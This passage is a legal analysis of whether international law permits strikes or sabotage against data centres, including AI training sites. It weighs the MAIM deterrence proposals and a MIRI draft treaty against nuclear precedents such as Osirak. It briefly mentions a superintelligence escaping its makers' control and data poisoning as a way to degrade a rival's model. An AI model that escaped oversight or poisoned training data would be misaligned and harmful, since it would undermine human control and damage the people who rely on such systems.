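An attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In the ICRC's view, if Iran could have cut off a military user by hacking, or hit only the part of a building that served the military, it had to do that instead. Attackers must also give warning when circumstances permit. A warning could be especially useful for data centres, because customers can copy their data to another country within hours or days. The Iranian news agency Tasnim published its list of "enemy technology infrastructure" ten days after the first strikes.

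Parties to a conflict must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under their own control from attack. Moffet and Travers conclude that states should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, much as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that states that cannot separate the two should at least keep military work away from health and banking data.

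Feasibility limits how far governments can separate military from civilian data. Israel says that commercial clouds give it computing power its own centres cannot match. Hickey, Glick and colleagues, writing as lawyers who advise companies, point out in *In the Line of Fire* (2026) that providers often separate the two kinds of data only by software, on the same machines. They doubt that many companies can do more at present. A government that carelessly mixes military and civilian data breaks its own obligation, but the attacker must still take care.

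### General condemnations of Iran's attacks

It is not clear whether any government or UN body has condemned the data-centre strikes separately from Iran's other attacks. Security Council Resolution 2817 dealt with Iran's attacks on the Gulf states as a whole. Human Rights Watch accused Iran of unlawfully targeting civilian objects such as financial centres, but did not mention data centres. UNIDIR, a UN body, analysed the strikes without condemning them.

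We can learn little about how states see the legal status of data centres from their general condemnations of Iran's strikes, because a government that thinks Iran had no right to bomb the Emirates objects to every drone that lands there, whatever it hits. States would have to say whether a data centre that serves an army is a lawful target, and many have reasons to avoid the question. The United States and Israel, for example, take the wider view of when shared buildings are lawful targets and have reportedly bombed data centres themselves.

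### Proposals for special protection

Nuclear power stations have a special rule because an attack can release radiation over people who have nothing to do with the war. A burning data centre releases nothing comparable. Losing one is more like losing a telephone exchange or an electricity substation, which may be very serious but which the ordinary rules already cover. Calling data centres "critical infrastructure", as several governments do in their domestic law, does not change which rules apply. According to another Just Security analysis, words such as "critical" and "essential" have no legal effect on whether an object is civilian.

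SMEX wants states to treat data centres as unlawful targets, in return for a firewall between military and civilian use. The firewall is the important part of this proposal, because without it an army could run its targeting systems from a protected building, and an enemy losing soldiers to those systems would not respect the protection for long.

Hickey and colleagues discuss two initiatives, neither of which would have stopped the drones. Since 2015, UN expert and working groups have agreed that states should not damage critical public infrastructure, but these norms are not binding and concern cyber operations. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic version of the red cross to mark the systems of hospitals and aid organisations. It would help an attacker who wants to avoid a hospital's servers, but it is not designed for a building that a hospital shares with an army.

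A narrower rule might protect only data centres with no military users. States would then have to agree on who decides whether a site qualifies, the question over which the talks on peaceful reactors failed in the 1980s. For reactors, states can at least ask the IAEA what its inspectors have found. No equivalent body inspects data centres, and one would have a harder job, because a cloud company can move a military customer's work to another building or country without anyone outside noticing.

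## What the nuclear precedents imply for a strike on an AI facility

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain because Amazon supported the American military. Several researchers and former officials have discussed a different kind of attack, in which a state would destroy a data centre in peacetime because of the AI somebody was about to build there. They worry about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The country that built it first might dominate all the others or lose control of it.

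### Who has proposed such strikes

The best-known prediction is that great powers will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made it in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

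Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states would probably threaten to "preemptively sabotage" any project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival. This is the language of self-defence, but a government that claims self-defence needs evidence that an armed attack is coming, and a rival's lead in AI is not an armed attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had gone further in TIME magazine in 2023. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts that he called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, whose signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" even in a country that had not signed. In the online argument that followed, one reader cited the Osirak raid as a precedent, and another replied that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised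 it. The second reader was right about the law, but Osirak shows that a government may strike anyway. The Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have since drafted such a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions", including military strikes, against a state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. The attacker would need credible evidence, could use force only as a last resort, and would have to state publicly what it had attacked, why, and when it would stop.

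The draft bases this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the danger. That is a claim to preventive force. The draft applies the word "imminently" to a state about to start forbidden AI work, whereas the legal test is whether a state is about to attack.

The commentary on Article XII cites several precedents, including the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and Stuxnet, a computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel. These cases show that states have attacked programmes they feared, but not that the attacks were legal. The commentary leaves out Osirak, on which the Security Council ruled.

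The idea has also reached the Center for a New American Security, a well-connected Washington think tank. In its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), former White House official Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes lists missiles and bombs as the final and "most dangerous" option in the words quoted by TechRadar, though its headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes his recommendation sound like a call for war.

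*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that any country's supercomputers or power grids could then look like a "strategic threat" to someone else. Ireland and Spain had a similar worry in 1981 about who would decide which reactors were dangerous. The commentary is not the Chinese government's legal position, but it suggests what China might say.

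Critics of MAIM have mostly asked whether it would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that it would. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high and think the arrangement could stay stable only while rivals could monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Burdette and Demelash study what might tempt a state to attack first in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make the United States more resilient than try to win or slow the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint over what it accurately, in legal terms, calls "threats of preventive war".

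The most direct legal answer predates most of these proposals. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked in 2024 whether the United States could lawfully disrupt China's AI development. They concluded that developing AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. They thought some cyber sabotage might still be lawful because it is too mild to count as force.

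### How a data centre differs from a reactor

Most of the differences between data centres and reactors make a strike on a data centre harder to justify, but a few remove objections that governments raised in the nuclear cases.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. No treaty in force limits how capable an AI model a state may build, so an attacker could not accuse its target of violating one. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ said that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted a limit. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, sees a serious gap because the Charter and humanitarian law do so little to regulate peacetime preparation for war with disruptive technologies. An attacker could cite this gap to argue that force was necessary, since it had no legal procedure for stopping its rival. But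 even a state with no other remedy may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack.

AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA. The victim could not point to a clean inspection record the way Iraq did in 1981, and other governments could not complain that the attacker had damaged an inspection system they relied on. The attacker would have no noncompliance finding to cite, so it would have to ask other governments to trust its own intelligence, which has been harder since the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

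The NPT and Resolution 487 recognise a right to peaceful nuclear technology. No treaty recognises a similar right to AI, but this hardly weakens the legal case of a state whose AI facility is struck, because states may generally do what international law does not forbid. The nuclear right also requires that the programme stay peaceful, and states that develop AI have accepted no such condition.

Governments owned the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed, whereas companies own most large data centres, often in foreign countries. A strike on an American company's data centre in the Emirates would be an attack on the Emirates, not on the United States, but the US government would have reason to protest, as would any government whose banks or hospitals used the site. Private ownership also makes hostile intent harder to prove, because a company's training of a powerful model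 for sale doesn't show whether its government plans to attack anyone.

Humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh the harm to an AI facility's civilian users. This objection to a strike is weaker for a site that only trains new models, because few outside customers would lose service.

Bombing a data centre releases no radiation, so one of the main reasons for sparing reactors does not apply. Israel's reason for haste in 1981 does not apply either. It said it had to strike Osirak before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards would release radiation. Waiting a year to bomb a data centre would not increase the danger to people nearby, so a state has no humanitarian reason to strike before it is sure of the threat.

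It would also be very hard to tell when the last chance to act had come. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and experts know roughly how much a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of AI training would produce dangerous abilities. They propose a cautious limit, a ban on training that takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as many. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence might be "neither discrete nor observable". A government could therefore believe for years that its last chance was about to pass.

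MIRI's greatest fear is human extinction, which its researchers think a superintelligence would probably cause after escaping its makers' control. That would not be an armed attack by the country where a company built the system. International law also has a plea of necessity, which covers grave and imminent dangers that don't come from an attack. In 1967, for example, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters, to burn the leaking oil, and no state protested. But Britain did not bomb another country's territory. Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and most lawyers count the ban on force as one.

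Finally, a strike might not remove the danger. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another building, so bombing the site where it was trained may come too late. Bombing the site before training finishes would do more, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. But the owner could move the work elsewhere, and the government could give the country's surviving chips to a single project, much as Saddam Hussein expanded his weapons programme after Osirak. These possibilities would weaken the attacker's claim that the strike was necessary. Bombing many sites would make success more likely, but would be harder to defend as proportionate.

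### A missile strike in peacetime

Suppose a government fires missiles at a commercial site where a foreign company is training a large model. The two countries are at peace. The government tells the Security Council that the model would have become a superintelligence and that this was the last chance to stop it.

Osirak is the closest precedent for a strike on an AI facility. Such a strike would be unlawful under existing law if nobody had attacked the striking state or was about to. It might be lawful if that state could prove that its rival had decided to use the AI model in an attack, for example to disable the striking state's air defences before an invasion, and that nothing else would prevent it. The striking state would also have to show that talks could not have worked. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives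 to set up a channel for more talks. A strike while such talks were open would meet the same objection as the strikes on Iran. The state that was hit would have suffered an armed attack and could lawfully use force to defend itself.

Many governments would probably call a strike on an AI facility illegal, as they did after the strikes on Osirak in 1981 and Iran in 2025, because any country with a computing industry could be next. A formal condemnation is much less certain. The United States and China, which lead the field and have the most to fear from each other's progress, can each veto a Security Council resolution. There is no international AI agency whose board could vote instead, and the General Assembly did not vote on the strikes on Iran in the summer of 2025. Governments friendly to the attacker would probably talk about the danger of the technology and avoid the legal question.

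The nuclear precedents are a poor guide to a strike on an AI facility in the United States or China. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. A strike on either the United States or China would risk nuclear war, and other governments would care more about preventing that than about judging whether the strike was legal.

### The same strike during a war

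For a strike between two countries already at war, the closest nuclear precedents are Iraq's raids on Bushehr and the coalition's bombing of Tuwaitha in 1991. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres are an even closer precedent.

If the attacker started the war illegally, the strike is illegal too. Even a state defending itself lawfully may strike an AI facility only if it is a military objective. A commercial facility does not become a military objective merely because better AI will eventually make the enemy stronger.

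Military planners may disagree. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats data centres and their supplies of chips, electricity and water as means of weakening a rival's AI and so its national power, and gives Iran's drone strikes as an example. Attacking them for this purpose may be sound strategy, but a gradual loss of national power does not meet humanitarian law's requirement of a definite military advantage.

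Other governments would probably say little about the strike itself, as they did when Iran hit data centres. A government that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to claim that a war is already under way, as the United States did over Iran. The United States could hardly claim that about China, which it has not fought since the Korean War.

### Sabotage that nobody admits

In the third case, chips at a training site burn out, or a model turns out much worse than its builders expected. The company and its government suspect a foreign state but say nothing in public. Al-Kibar is the closest precedent for the silence, and Stuxnet for the method.

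Whether sabotage counts as a use of force depends on what the saboteur does. Wrecking the cooling system so that the chips burn probably counts, and secrecy does not make it lawful. Data poisoning means slipping false examples into a model's training data so that it learns the wrong things. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen think this is unlikely to count as force, in which case the saboteur would not need to plead self-defence.

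Data poisoning could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide. Corn and Jensen say this depends on the intended outcome. By that test, quietly making one model worse might not be coercion, but ruining one model after another until the government gives up its programme probably would be. France and some other states also hold that a damaging cyber operation violates the sovereignty of the country where the computers are, while Britain denies that such a separate rule exists. Corn and Jensen's view that careful sabotage can be lawful is therefore plausible but not settled.

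The most likely reaction to sabotage of an AI facility is silence, because the company has customers to reassure and the government may not want to reveal how its security failed. Corn and Jensen observe that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but that no state has said so. Stokes, as TechRadar quotes him, thinks cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The lower risk of retaliation makes sabotage more tempting than missiles, but, as with al-Kibar, nobody could convincingly cite the silence as consent.

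### Whether an inspection treaty would protect data centres

If a treaty created inspections for AI, a state whose data centre was bombed could complain, as the Security Council did in Resolution 487, that the attack threatened inspections everywhere. Iran, however, has concluded from its own experience that inspectors' findings helped to prepare the attack. Inspections under the draft by Scher and colleagues could both give a bombed state grounds for that complaint and help an attacker prepare.

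Under the draft, a state could keep large groups of AI chips only at monitored sites. The limit elsewhere would be the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States that accepted monitoring could keep using their chips, a bargain modelled on IAEA safeguards. A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree.

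This would help protect a state that kept the rules, because an attacker would struggle to produce credible evidence against chips that inspectors were watching. The Council would also review every strike afterwards and could act against a party that had misused Article XII. An earlier version of the text, *Article XII* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the Council to report its reviews to a conference of all the parties. Dropping that duty makes it easier for the two leading powers to excuse their own strikes.

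Under the draft treaty, a state accused of breaking the rules would be more exposed to attack than Iran was in 2025. The IAEA's Board can report a breach to the Security Council but cannot recommend an attack. Under the draft's Article XI, the Executive Council could find a violation and then recommend Protective Actions, so the treaty itself would create the link between findings and bombs that Iran alleges. An attacker would not have to wait for the finding, because Article XII requires only credible evidence. A government might therefore hesitate to tell inspectors where its chips were, just as Iran worries about revealing the location of its uranium.

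Scher and colleagues reply that states would probably use force against a rogue AI project whatever a treaty said. They think an explicit article on the use of force deters cheating and allows the treaty to set limits, such as banning strikes meant to seize territory or change a government. They also set deadlines of hours and days for resolving disputes, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before attacking. These are reasonable arguments about how states behave, but they do not establish a legal right to strike.

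Consent might supply a legal basis among the parties, since a state can agree to the use of force on its territory. But it is doubtful that joining a treaty years earlier would count as consent to a particular air raid that the government now opposed. A state that never joined has not consented to anything, and the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty that UN members sign. The draft would also apply Article XII to states that had left the agreement. The precedent cited for this is Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon. But it was the Security Council that acted against North Korea, and it did not authorise anyone to bomb the country.

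A treaty closer to the nuclear model would leave any use of force to the Security Council and say plainly that a finding of a violation gives no party a right to attack. It could also ban attacks on data centres, as the agreement between India and Pakistan bans attacks on nuclear facilities. Such a treaty would protect data centres better than the MIRI draft, and inspectors would probably learn more. But if inspectors missed a secret project, or a veto blocked the response to one, the other parties could not lawfully use force to stop it until an attack was imminent. Israel complained about the same weakness in 1981.
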